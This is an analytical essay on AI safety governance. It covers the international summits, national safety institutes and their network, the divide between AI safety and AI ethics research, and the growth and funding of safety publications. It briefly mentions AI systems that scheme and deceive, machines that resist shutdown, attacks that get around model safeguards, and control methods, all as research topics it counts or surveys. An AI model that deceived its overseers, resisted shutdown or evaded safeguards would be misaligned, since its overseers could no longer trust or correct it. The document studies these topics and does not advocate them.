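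The Chinese government's own event is the World AI Conference in Shanghai. At the 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Five national ministries or commissions and the Shanghai government organized the 2026 conference, which ran from July 17 to 20. According to Brookings, officials expected more than 1,400 guests, over 140 forums and more than 300 product launches. Safety was a fairly small part of the event. The national planning commission released an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing power, open technology and "security governance."

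Twenty-nine countries, none of them Western and few of them African, signed the agreement to set up Li's organization. Some participants in a Brookings discussion in July thought the effort was more about appearances than commitments. They described China's message to other governments as an offer to help them build their own AI, which is much closer to the theme of the New Delhi summit than to Bletchley's.

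Chinese safety bodies are harder to describe than the British institute. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues found a Chinese AI Safety Network that joined several research organizations but had few links to the government. Its website was only in English, which suggests that the network existed largely for foreign visitors. They could not tell whether the projects it listed were its own or work that its members would have done anyway. In February 2025, during the Paris summit, leading Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association, which acts as the counterpart to foreign safety institutes. It is a coalition of existing organizations, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of AI, rather than a new agency with its own laboratory.

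Some evidence suggests that international work on AI safety has influenced Chinese regulation. Participants in the Brookings discussion said that Chinese AI law uses the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk from the International AI Safety Report, and that officials track risks under those headings. They disagreed about whether policymakers take catastrophic risk seriously yet. Some thought policymakers would first need evidence of AI that matches people at most mental tasks, while others thought that recent American models and policies had already begun to change minds. These are mostly the impressions of outsiders, who have few ways to check them because Chinese politics is opaque.

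### Singapore's list of research problems

Singapore used its good relations with both the United States and China to host a meeting that either country would have found difficult to host. On April 26, 2025, while the machine-learning conference ICLR was in the city, more than 100 people from 11 countries met to agree on what safety researchers should work on. They came from American and Chinese universities, from safety institutes, and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

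The result was the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in May. A planning committee that included Bengio, Russell, Tegmark, Zhang and Xue Lan of Tsinghua drafted it, and the participants discussed and revised the draft. It sorts the problems by when they arise:

- *Assessment* means finding out how dangerous a system is, for example by measuring whether it could help someone make a weapon.
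- *Development* means building systems that do what people intend, including specifying the goal properly in the first place.
- *Control* means watching a system once it is in use and being able to correct it or switch it off.

Each layer is meant to catch some of the failures that the others miss. If designers overlook a flaw, the system might still fail a test before release, or somebody might notice its odd behavior afterwards.

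The organizers got Americans and Chinese to agree by asking about research rather than regulation. They looked for work that rivals would gain from sharing. Competing aircraft makers share safety information because any crash scares passengers away from all of them, and the consensus applies the same reasoning to AI. A better way to detect deceptive behavior in models would help both Chinese and American companies without making their products more powerful.

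The consensus carries the names of individual researchers, so it doesn't bind any government or company. Much of its list resembled the agenda from Puerto Rico ten years earlier, and it differed mainly in who endorsed it. The Puerto Rico agenda had come from a mostly Western group, but scientists from Tsinghua helped write the consensus.

Singapore already had an organization that could follow up on the meeting. Araujo and colleagues explain that the government redirected the Digital Trust Centre, a research body that had received about $37 million in 2022, toward safety and evaluation. It named the center its AI safety institute in May 2024, a year before the meeting.

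### Japan, South Korea, India and Kenya

Japan founded its AI safety institute in February 2024 without hosting any of the summits. It had led the G7 in 2023 and used that position to start the talks on advanced AI known as the Hiroshima Process. Araujo and colleagues group the Japanese institute with the British and American ones because all three focus on testing advanced models and none has regulatory powers. They describe the Japanese institute's work on standards as light-touch and could not establish its budget.

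South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit, inside a government-funded research institute for electronics and telecommunications. India announced one in January 2025, a year before its own summit, and planned to spread the work among universities and other partners instead of building a single laboratory. Araujo and colleagues had noted in 2024 that people in India accepted that safety mattered but were thinking mostly about health, education and farming. The researchers guessed that a second wave of institutes with more interest in AI's benefits might appeal to developing countries.

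Kenya signed the Bletchley Declaration and is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes. Its officials can therefore take part in technical discussions with much richer governments, even though Kenya has not hosted a summit and does not have a large budget. But membership is poor evidence that many people in Kenya work on loss of control.

Priorities also differ within countries. Brookings reports that in the consultations before the UN Dialogue in Geneva, governments put building their own capacity first, while nearly every other group put safety first. A country's scientists and charities may therefore disagree with a government that prefers to talk about access to AI.

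### The network drops "safety" too

The institutes formed an international network, and the US government hosted its founding meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the presidential election. The members compared the results of their first joint test of a model and set priorities. Governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated fakes. At that point the network looked like the most durable result of the summits, because its members had technical staff who could work together between them.

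UK AISI lists institutes in nine countries and the European Union: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The list has never included China, and it does not include India, which hosted the largest of the summits.

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego in December 2025, during the week of NeurIPS. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced afterwards that the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network has refocused on the science behind testing.

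The network probably dropped "safety" from its name to keep the United States, where most of the leading models are made, as a member. The U.S. administration disliked the word but could defend belonging to a network focused on measurement. The American center hosted the San Diego meeting, and its parent body, NIST (2026), wrote that the center would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement.

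The network has since produced practical guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which Singapore's institute published in July, covers how to decide what a test is meant to show and how to choose a suitable one. In an automated evaluation, software gives a model many questions or tasks and scores the results. Two institutes that do this differently may reach opposite conclusions about the same model, so an agreed method is useful. However, the guidance does not settle how a government should respond to a worrying result, and the network has no authority to decide that.

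### Did hosting create the institutes?

Hosting a summit might lead a country to create an institute, since the host needs experts and something to announce. Or governments that already planned to create one may have been keener to host. A first check is whether the plan for the institute came before the decision to host.

| Country | Safety body | Meeting it hosted | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
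| Britain | Taskforce, April 2023; institute, November 2023 | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | The taskforce |
| United States | Institute, November 2023 | San Francisco, November 2024 | The institute |
| Japan | Institute, February 2024 | None of the summits | |
| Singapore | Institute, May 2024 | Research meeting, April 2025 | The institute |
| South Korea | Institute, November 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 | The summit |
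| India | Institute, January 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 | The institute |
| Australia | Institute, 2026 | None of the summits | |

South Korea is the only clear case of a country hosting a summit before it set up an AI safety body. The order can mislead, however, because governments know they will host long before the summit takes place. France had an evaluation center by the autumn of 2024, but it had known since Bletchley that a summit was coming. Britain is better evidence that existing government interest led to a summit, since it announced its taskforce in April 2023 and its summit in June. Even there, the summit probably helped turn a temporary taskforce into an institute with a mission that other governments could recognize.

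Neither explanation fits Japan, Canada or Australia, which founded institutes without hosting a summit. Araujo and colleagues write that the British process leading up to Bletchley heavily influenced all the early institutes, and that governments used the first two summits to announce news about them. Attending may therefore have mattered as much as hosting. Ministers who share a stage with other ministers want something to announce, and Britain had supplied a model that was easy to copy. A visit was enough for Australia, which opened its institute in 2026, the year after Jade Leung went there to meet government leaders. UK AISI calls it the Australian AI Safety Institute, so it also kept the word "safety", which Britain and the United States had dropped.

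The European Union created its AI Office mainly through ordinary lawmaking, and it began work on its AI law before any of the summits. The office has an AI safety unit and belongs to the network, where it has the most legal power of any member. It also regulates the European AI market, which none of the early institutes can do in its own country.

Events did even less to sustain the institutes. The United States hosted the network's meetings in both San Francisco and San Diego, yet its center lost its directors and its public reports because the White House had other priorities. Successive British governments kept funding their country's institute, so it kept growing even as the summits turned to other subjects. So far, South Korea is the only country where the summit clearly came before the institute. Switzerland, which is not in the network, will become the second if it founds an institute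 after the Geneva summit in June 2027.

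## Who decided what counts as AI safety, and who was left out?

Organizers define what counts as AI safety by choosing guests, reviewers by choosing papers, and governments by naming institutes, and they rarely have to defend their definitions. In 2009, AAAI's panel judged the ideas of Bostrom and Yudkowsky without inviting either of them. The British hosts at Bletchley Park left bias to other forums. AAAI's alignment track penalized papers that ignored the alignment literature.

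By the time governments founded AI safety institutes, two groups of researchers were trying to protect people from AI, and they seldom worked together.

### Separate conferences and separate words

Two AI ethics conferences, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), began in 2018, seven years before IASEAI's first meeting. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 ethics papers by taking everything these two conferences had published. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety alone, so they assembled 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

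AI ethics and AI safety share many problems but describe them differently. Researchers in both fields want to know why a system produced a particular output. Ethics researchers usually want an explanation that a person can use, for example to contest a refused loan, while safety researchers are more likely to trace the computation inside the model to predict or control its behavior. Words such as "injustice" and "recourse" appear almost only in the ethics papers, and discussion of catastrophic risks and backdoor attacks appears almost only in the safety papers.

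Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model score how far each paper discussed the other field's positions and how far it combined the concerns of both fields. 95.4% of the papers scored low on both scales. Of the other 163, 72 put the two sets of concerns side by side without discussing where they conflict, 59 tried to join them, and 32 rejected the other field's approach outright. About 1.5% of ethics papers rejected the other field's approach, more than four times the rate among safety papers.

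The 95.4% sounds worse than it is, because most scientific papers ignore neighboring fields. Someone who measures bias in a hiring program has no particular reason to discuss machines that resist shutdown. The scores are also rough. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of them by hand, their own judgments at first matched the model's scores only moderately, and they changed some of those judgments after reading the model's explanations.

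### A community with its own institutions

Safety researchers had no conference, but they built other institutions. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied these for their 2024 ethnography of the field. Princeton CITP, the university technology policy center where they worked, lists the four sites they examined:

- web forums and career advice, through which people join the community;
- forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be;
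- AI safety research itself;
- prize competitions.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that building a community and producing knowledge reinforce each other at these sites, because recruits add to the research, which attracts more recruits. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and decides to work on risks from AI. The student takes a job at a company that builds language models and keeps reading safety research on the same forums. Because members also work in companies, universities and policy organizations, their ideas spread well beyond the forums.

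In 2022 the Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, offered $500,000 to anyone whose analysis substantially changed its forecasts. The fund put the chance of a disastrous loss of control at 15% if someone built human-level AI by 2070, and would pay for an argument that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%. A skeptic could win, but entrants had to post or link their work on one of three forums that the AI safety community already used. The fund closed after Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt.

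Among the remaining donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. That is about twenty times what Musk promised in 2015. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticism more credible. Donors from the same circle pay for much of the training that new alignment researchers receive. Many of these researchers publish on the Alignment Forum, where even people who work in AI alignment must win the trust of existing members to join.

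David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at ordinary conferences. One common answer was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Some researchers who study language models complain that newcomers from this community rediscover methods others have already published.

The community's defenders can reply that they had little choice. Krueger says most academics considered alignment "very fringe" until quite recently, and peer review takes months in a field where models change within weeks. Ahmed and colleagues also did not examine AI ethics in the same depth, so their study cannot show that safety is the more closed of the two. A self-reinforcing community is not necessarily wrong, either. People who had correctly spotted a neglected danger would probably also write on forums, train students and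 look for sympathetic donors. But members of such a community may find it harder to notice if they are mistaken.

### Who writes with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics research by looking at who wrote papers together. They started with 102,329 papers published by twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that used at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model remove false matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

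Roytburg and Miller gave each paper a score of *s*/(*s* + *e*), where *s* is the number of safety keywords it matched and *e* the number of ethics keywords. Scores run from 0 (pure ethics) to 1 (pure safety). They scored each author the same way, based on that author's papers. They then drew a network linking people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set.

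In this network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Roytburg and Miller also found that 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected by a chain of at most five collaborations. When they shuffled the field labels at random and left the network unchanged, the share was 21.5%.

The second comparison suggests a smaller gap than the first. The two fields are separate, but many people have worked in both. Among authors with two or more papers, 51% had a mixed record, which the labels obscure. Roytburg and Miller emphasize that the best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, which makes the connection look fragile. But most of this concentration comes from how researchers in general collaborate, since the figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels.

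Part of the separation comes from disagreement about what counts as evidence. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers from both fields and interviewed 17. They found that technical researchers valued studies of human subjects less than the other researchers did and collaborated less across disciplines. Bo's team recruited participants mainly through IASEAI's 2026 conference, which is meant to bring the fields together, so the divide may well be wider among researchers who did not attend. About 91% of those surveyed were in North America or Europe.

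### What should the word cover?

Some people who work on AI ethics think they have been doing safety research all along. Whether they are right depends on how AI safety is defined, and governments have not agreed on a definition either.

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares two American texts. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights covered harm from systems in ordinary use, including discrimination. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, mainly covered models that could cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A program that unfairly rejects job applicants could satisfy the bill but fail the Blueprint's test. Wang calls safety a *boundary object*, something that lets different groups cooperate because each can understand it in its own way.

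The vagueness of the term "AI safety" let President Biden's 2023 executive order cover civil rights, lost jobs and biological threats under one heading, but the organizers of a meeting for a hundred people have to choose a subject. During the Bletchley summit, Kamala Harris challenged Britain's choice. If an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit fake photographs, she asked, "is that not existential for her?"

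In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue for the broad definition, which covers all work to prevent harm from AI. They distinguish the definition people would give if asked from the one people apply in practice. Many safety researchers would probably accept the broad definition, but they often describe their field in terms of future catastrophes or as a branch of safety engineering.

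Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which definition would be best. A field's boundary influences what its members read, whom they work with, how they judge research and which experts politicians consult. A boundary that excludes bias therefore has drawbacks, even if nobody intended them. They argue that a broad definition would let people compare all efforts to reduce harm on their merits and would give researchers on social harms a place in political discussions about safety. They also point out that the methods overlap, since developers can filter hateful material out of a model's training data in much the same way as instructions for making weapons.

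The summits suggest that defining AI safety broadly also has a drawback. France widened the agenda in Paris, and the final statement no longer mentioned loss of control. When "AI safety" covers every harm, officials can pick the least awkward ones. People who work on loss of control also need a name for their work. The broad definition seems better for deciding whom a government should consult, while the narrow one has advantages for planning a two-day meeting.

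### Whose harm counts?

Silva (2026) deliberately uses the narrow definition in *Whose Safety?* because it has consequences inside companies. Frontier developers' safety frameworks generally require safeguards when a model could help with weapons of mass destruction or serious cyberattacks, or might escape control. Most have no comparable threshold for racial discrimination, although Nvidia's and Cohere's address discrimination.

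Silva used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. Silva admits that this is partly circular, because the models were instructed to put most work on social bias in the ethics category. But regardless of how the papers were sorted, only 3 of the 254 that dealt with race across the two fields described the harm in the language of safety. Yet some of these papers were about harm from safety measures themselves, such as the finding that attempts to remove toxic language from models can harm people who speak African American English.

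To explain this, Silva draws on the writer Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he represented all of humanity. If Wynter is right, researchers who promise to protect humanity are still deciding whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts merely as bias. The numbers fit this reading but do not prove it, because safety papers rarely mention any group of people. Only 11% refer to harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. About 1% study human subjects, while 94% rely on automated measurements. Safety papers leave out Black communities at least partly because they focus on models rather than the people affected by them.

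### A convening for "a different AI safety"

Critics of the narrow definition have also held events. The Columbia Convening, which followed Mozilla and Columbia University's letter on openness, took place on the eve of the safety institutes' founding meeting in the same city. The hosts called the resulting agenda "A Research Agenda for a Different AI Safety".

François and colleagues think safety depends on the whole system in use at least as much as on the model inside it. For example, speech-recognition software for doctors has inserted racial remarks and imaginary treatments into patients' records. A laboratory that tests a model only for dangerous capabilities would probably miss this. The agenda therefore calls for longer lists of harms and more involvement of the people a system affects, along with shared safety tools, better content filters and stronger safeguards for AI agents.

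The hosts wanted developers in the discussion because developers often have to turn a safety policy into a working product. This brought in people who had played little part in the debate about superintelligence. But François and colleagues acknowledge that the communities most affected by AI still have too few ways to take part. The participants also included staff of Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which release or host open models and would benefit if governments came to see openness as a form of safety. A new event changes who decides what counts as AI safety, but its hosts also have interests in the outcome.

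### Did safety crowd out ethics?

The most serious charge against AI safety is that its success hurt people whom AI was already harming. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Critics who make it say that talent, money and attention are limited, and that safety advocates spend them on disasters that may never happen while people who face discrimination have to wait.

Some leading advocates rank the two kinds of danger. Silva quotes Tegmark, who said in 2023 that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton also said that machines smarter than people were a more serious threat than bias. But thinking one problem is worse doesn't necessarily take anything away from work on the other, so the charge also needs evidence that attention to one reduced attention to the other.

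*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the distraction argument into two steps: talk of extinction increases hype about AI and investment in it, and this distracts people from present harms. The first step may reverse cause and effect, since ChatGPT could have attracted the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. The second step does not necessarily follow, because companies also worry about immediate harms that could damage their brands. The paper grants that executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could distract from current harms.

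*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Hoes and Gilardi tested the effect on individuals and found that people who encountered stories about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that attention to existential risk distracts people from present harms. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because it is harder for a summit to discuss two issues at once than for a reader to worry about both.

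Publication figures also suggest that safety did not displace ethics. Silva counted 318 ethics papers in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025, and their share of all papers stayed at roughly 5% to 7% even as safety papers overtook them. Most of safety's gain in share must therefore have come from other subjects. However, the share of ethics papers at the general machine-learning and language conferences slipped to 4.2% in 2025, so safety may have displaced some ethics work there. Ethics might also have grown faster if safety had not become fashionable, and paper counts cannot rule that out.

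The evidence on money and talent is much thinner. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that funding may be a main cause of the hostility between the fields, but they did not study it. Donors who gave because they feared extinction would not necessarily have paid for audits of hiring software instead. It is more plausible that safety drew talent away from fairness research, because a doctoral student can write only one thesis. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a training program for safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Some of those applicants might otherwise have studied fairness.

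The charge that AI safety displaced AI ethics is strongest for government attention, since the Bletchley hosts chose to focus on future dangers rather than present discrimination. But both fields seem to have lost more to commerce than to each other. If safety alone had displaced ethics, ethics should have recovered when the summits moved on from safety. Instead, the New Delhi declaration avoided the words "diversity" and "safety", and much of the attention went to investment.

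Some researchers reject the choice between addressing present harms and existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI does now can make other threats to humanity worse. For instance, false information that destroys trust in health officials could make a future pandemic deadlier. Others complain that ethics researchers may ask for "justice" without telling an engineer what to change in a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument.

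Roytburg and Miller propose tests that would require expertise in both safety and ethics, such as checking whether a model can resist attempts to get around its safeguards while treating different groups fairly. They presented their work at the 2026 IASEAI conference, and they note that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

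## Did the events change what researchers study?

About one in 200 main-track papers at the leading AI conferences was about AI safety in 2020, and about one in 16 was by 2025. The pause letter, the statement on extinction and the first three government summits all fell between those dates, but they may not be the cause of the increase. In the same period, ChatGPT was released, researchers received a great deal of new funding, and they gained access to capable language models that they could download and whose inner workings they could study.

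### How to count a safety paper

The figures come from Silva's study of race in safety research, which also contains the most useful recent count of safety papers. It covers four general AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three on language and three on ethics.

Silva had language models sort the papers in two stages, using only titles and abstracts. In the first stage, a cheap model put each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or everything else. It put unclear cases in safety or ethics, because the second stage could remove papers but not recover them. This produced 3,172 candidate safety papers. In the second stage, a model with much longer instructions scored how central safety was to each candidate. Removing the papers that raised safety only as a side note left 2,182.

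To check the results, Silva repeated both stages on samples with a model from a different family. The two models agreed on 98% of papers in the first stage and 85% in the second. The 85% is weaker evidence than it seems because most candidates pass the second stage, so two models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, runs from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). It was 0.89 for the first stage but only 0.46 for the second. One of the researchers then read the abstracts on which the models disagreed, and agreed with the main model in 29 of 34 second-stage cases but only 12 of 30 first-stage cases. All of the main model's first-stage mistakes were papers it should have dropped, which the second stage could still remove.

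Nobody checked for papers that both models got wrong in the same way, so the exact level is uncertain. The trend looks more reliable, since the counts taken before and after the second stage rose together.

The definition matters more than the errors. Silva's narrow definition covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition that includes robustness and formal verification. Silva could match 1,882 of the papers they had classified as safety, and only 27% of those met the narrower definition. Most of the rest fell under reliability or general machine learning. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the safety literature, gives an idea of what falls between the two definitions. A significant portion of the papers it covers are about safe reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error and must avoid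 doing damage as it learns.

The 6.4% figure for 2025 is safety's share of papers at ten selective conferences, under a narrow definition. Safety's share of all AI research is probably lower, because much of that research applies existing methods to medicine, engineering or business and appears in other venues.

### The timing test

The ten conferences nearly tripled in size between 2020 and 2025, so shares are a better guide than counts. The row for 2021 and 2022 comes from subtracting the other years from the total.

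| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The first row offers little evidence that the early meetings transformed research. Five years after Puerto Rico and four after the first safety workshop at ICML, the ten conferences accepted 34 safety papers between them. Silva leaves out workshops, where most of the early work appeared, so some of the later growth may be work that moved from workshops into the main tracks.

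Studies of the wider literature do show an earlier rise. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in research activity since 2015, and *AI Safety for Everyone* dates the growth from 2016. The Puerto Rico meeting took place in 2015 and the "Concrete Problems" paper appeared in 2016, but deep learning was also spreading through the whole discipline in those years, and *AI Safety for Everyone* assumes that this caused part of the growth.

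Submission deadlines provide a sharper test for the events of 2023, because a paper cannot result from something that happened after its authors submitted it. Conferences collect papers many months before they meet. The next table gives the deadlines for the four general conferences, which published about three-quarters of the papers in the study. "Both letters" means the pause letter of March 2023 and the statement on extinction of May 2023.

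| Conference | Papers due for 2023 | What had happened | Papers due for 2024 | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | August 2022 | Neither ChatGPT nor the letters | August 2023 | ChatGPT, both letters |
| ICLR | September 2022 | Neither ChatGPT nor the letters | September 2023 | ChatGPT, both letters |
| ICML | January 2023 | ChatGPT | February 2024 | ChatGPT, both letters, Bletchley |
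| NeurIPS | May 2023 | ChatGPT, the pause letter | May 2024 | ChatGPT, both letters, Bletchley |

The Bletchley summit did not contribute to the doubling of safety's share of papers in 2023, because every paper presented that year was finished or nearly finished before the summit in November. The statement on extinction was published about two weeks after the NeurIPS deadline. ChatGPT was released after the submission deadlines for AAAI and ICLR, which supplied 31% of that year's papers.

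The 2024 figures are harder to interpret. AAAI and ICLR, with a third of the year's papers, again closed submissions before the Bletchley summit. ICML closed three months after it, which left little time to think of a project, run the experiments and write them up. NeurIPS closed in the week of the Seoul summit, so Seoul could not have prompted that research either. However, authors can add a sentence about safety to a nearly finished paper, and can often revise the abstract after acceptance. Because the language models read only titles and abstracts, an event could raise the count of safety papers well before it changed anyone's research.

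Between 2020 and the two following years, safety's share grew by roughly a third a year. At that pace it would have reached about 1.1% in 2023, 1.5% in 2024 and 2% in 2025. This is a rough projection from very few papers, but it suggests that 2023 was only a little above trend and that the clear departure from it came with the 2024 conferences. Researchers submitted most of the papers for those conferences between the summer of 2023 and the summer of 2024.

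ChatGPT and both letters therefore remain possible causes, and Bletchley may have contributed to a change that had probably already begun. A breakdown of the 580 papers by conference would help show whether it did. If safety papers rose as steeply at AAAI and ICLR in 2024 as at ICML and NeurIPS, the summit could hardly have mattered. The published totals count safety papers by year and by conference separately, not for each conference in each year.

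The counts also cannot yet show whether the Paris summit's change of subject discouraged any researchers. The summit took place in February 2025, and only NeurIPS, of the four general conferences, took its 2025 submissions after that.

### What else happened in 2023

The timing of the growth can't show whether ChatGPT or the letters caused it, because the letters followed ChatGPT within six months and were partly a reaction to it. The comparison with ethics helps a little. ChatGPT gave people who study discrimination and privacy at least as much new material as it gave safety researchers, yet the share of ethics papers stayed roughly level. General excitement about AI doesn't explain that difference, so whatever caused the growth must have favored safety in particular.

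The events did favor safety, but so did the rules for sorting papers. Silva classifies an attack on a narrow image-recognition system as reliability research and an attack on a language model as safety research. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would therefore appear to have moved into AI safety, having changed little except the target. The rule is defensible because a tricked chatbot can do more harm than a mislabeled photograph. But such attacks and defenses make up a quarter of all the safety papers, and many of the researchers who wrote them may never have thought about the Bletchley summit or Bostrom's work.

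Access to models is another strong candidate. About 38% of the safety papers examine what happens inside a model, which outsiders can do only if the developer lets people download it. The same study found that 21% design attacks, for which a public chatbot is often enough. Both kinds of research became much easier in the months after ChatGPT's release. Meta, for example, began giving researchers its Llama language models in February 2023. A doctoral student looking for a topic that summer had a capable system to study, a public that cared about its failures, and several companies that might later offer a job. She could easily have chosen safety without any open letter.

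The letters may still have influenced how she described the work, and the timing test cannot rule that out. Two well-known statements signed by the leaders of her discipline made "safety" a respectable word to put in an abstract. I am inclined to give the systems most of the credit for the research and the events some of the credit for the label, though the counts alone are not enough to determine the proportions.

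### Did the money come first?

Funding is a rival explanation that dates back to the grants that followed the 2015 Puerto Rico conference. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events in the field up to June 2026, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety at $1.19 million in 2015, $43.2 million in 2017 and $81.7 million in 2021. A single $30 million grant to OpenAI makes up most of the 2017 figure.

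This money arrived years before the papers did. In 2021 and 2022, when the foundation's spending had already peaked, fewer than one main-track paper in a hundred was about safety. That is evidence against a quick effect but not a slow one, because a student who gets a fellowship in 2019 may publish her best work in 2024. The grants also do not match the topics researchers study. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, is the largest subject in safety research, yet *A genealogy of AI safety* finds only about $1 million in grants specifically for it. Companies and universities presumably paid for most of that work themselves.

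The sums are now much larger. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, lists eleven funders whose amounts for 2025 add up to roughly $550 million. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) accounts for $400 million. This is far above Transformer's figure for the same donor, probably because the bulletin counts all public grants from two funds, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks. The expected total for 2026 is about $1.8 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

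Many of these numbers are best guesses, and some money appears twice when one funder gives to another. The numbers also cover much more than research. The OpenAI Foundation's program, for instance, includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

Private donors still seem to provide most of the money for AI safety, although *A genealogy of AI safety* says government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. Its own figures make that claim doubtful. Its total of about $335 million from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026 includes only grants it could itemize, and Coefficient Giving alone appears to have given more than that in 2025. Governments have certainly become important funders, with $159 million attributed to the British institute and $74 million to ARIA, a British research agency.

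Public funding is the clearest way for a summit to affect what researchers study. In July 2025 the British institute (UK AISI), which the Bletchley summit had helped to establish, launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. The institute reports that it has chosen the first 60 grant winners and that the fund has grown from £15 million to £27 million, with support from Canada's safety institute, Amazon and Anthropic, among others. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that Canada's own program awarded $2.4 million in 2025.

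The Alignment Project could not have funded any of the papers counted up to 2025, since the NeurIPS deadline that year was in May. If the summits changed research by creating institutes that pay for it, the evidence should appear in papers at conferences from 2026 onward. Even then, the effect may be hard to see, because £27 million is small compared with what private donors plan to spend.

### What the new papers are about

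Three subjects make up 72% of the safety papers that Silva found. Interpretability accounts for 761 papers, red-teaming (attacking a model to find out how it fails) for 422, and alignment training (adjusting a model to behave as its developers intend) for 398.

Only 28 papers, or 1.3% of the total, cover the subjects that frightened the early advocates: 14 are on scheming and deception by AI systems, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, 2 on control (methods for keeping a system from doing damage even if it tries to) and 1 on biological risk.

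The mix of topics also changed as the field grew. In 2020 more than half of the safety papers were about understanding models, but by 2025 most were about attacking or constraining them. The number of papers on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal decision-maker would behave, changed little, from six in 2020 to about eight in 2025. Their share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because almost all the growth was in other topics.

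The name clearly spread faster than the worry behind it to some extent, though the figure of 28 papers makes the gap look larger than it is. The sorting gave each paper one main subject, so a method for detecting lies by looking inside a model would probably count as interpretability. Another 113 papers are about scalable oversight, which was on the 2016 list of concrete problems. Adding those and the agent foundations papers to the 28 gives 178 papers, or about 8%.

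Some of the popular subjects also grew out of the old concerns. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer, began partly as an attempt to give machines goals that are hard to write down. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces it back through a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues to "Concrete Problems". The number of preprints on the method in the dataset rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, by which time developers routinely used it to make chatbots helpful. This is a real success for a safety idea, though most of the people who use the method forget what it was for.

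Much of the work on catastrophic risk takes place outside the conferences. Organizations such as ARC Evals and Apollo Research, founded in 2022 and 2023, test models for dangerous abilities, as do the government institutes and the companies. These groups often publish their results as reports or show them only to the developer. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, did much of the early work on control. *A genealogy of AI safety* records 24 new safety organizations in 2024, although its author warns that recent years look busier partly because their records are easier to find. Researchers have an obvious reason not to publish results on biological risk at all, since a detailed account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen would itself be dangerous.

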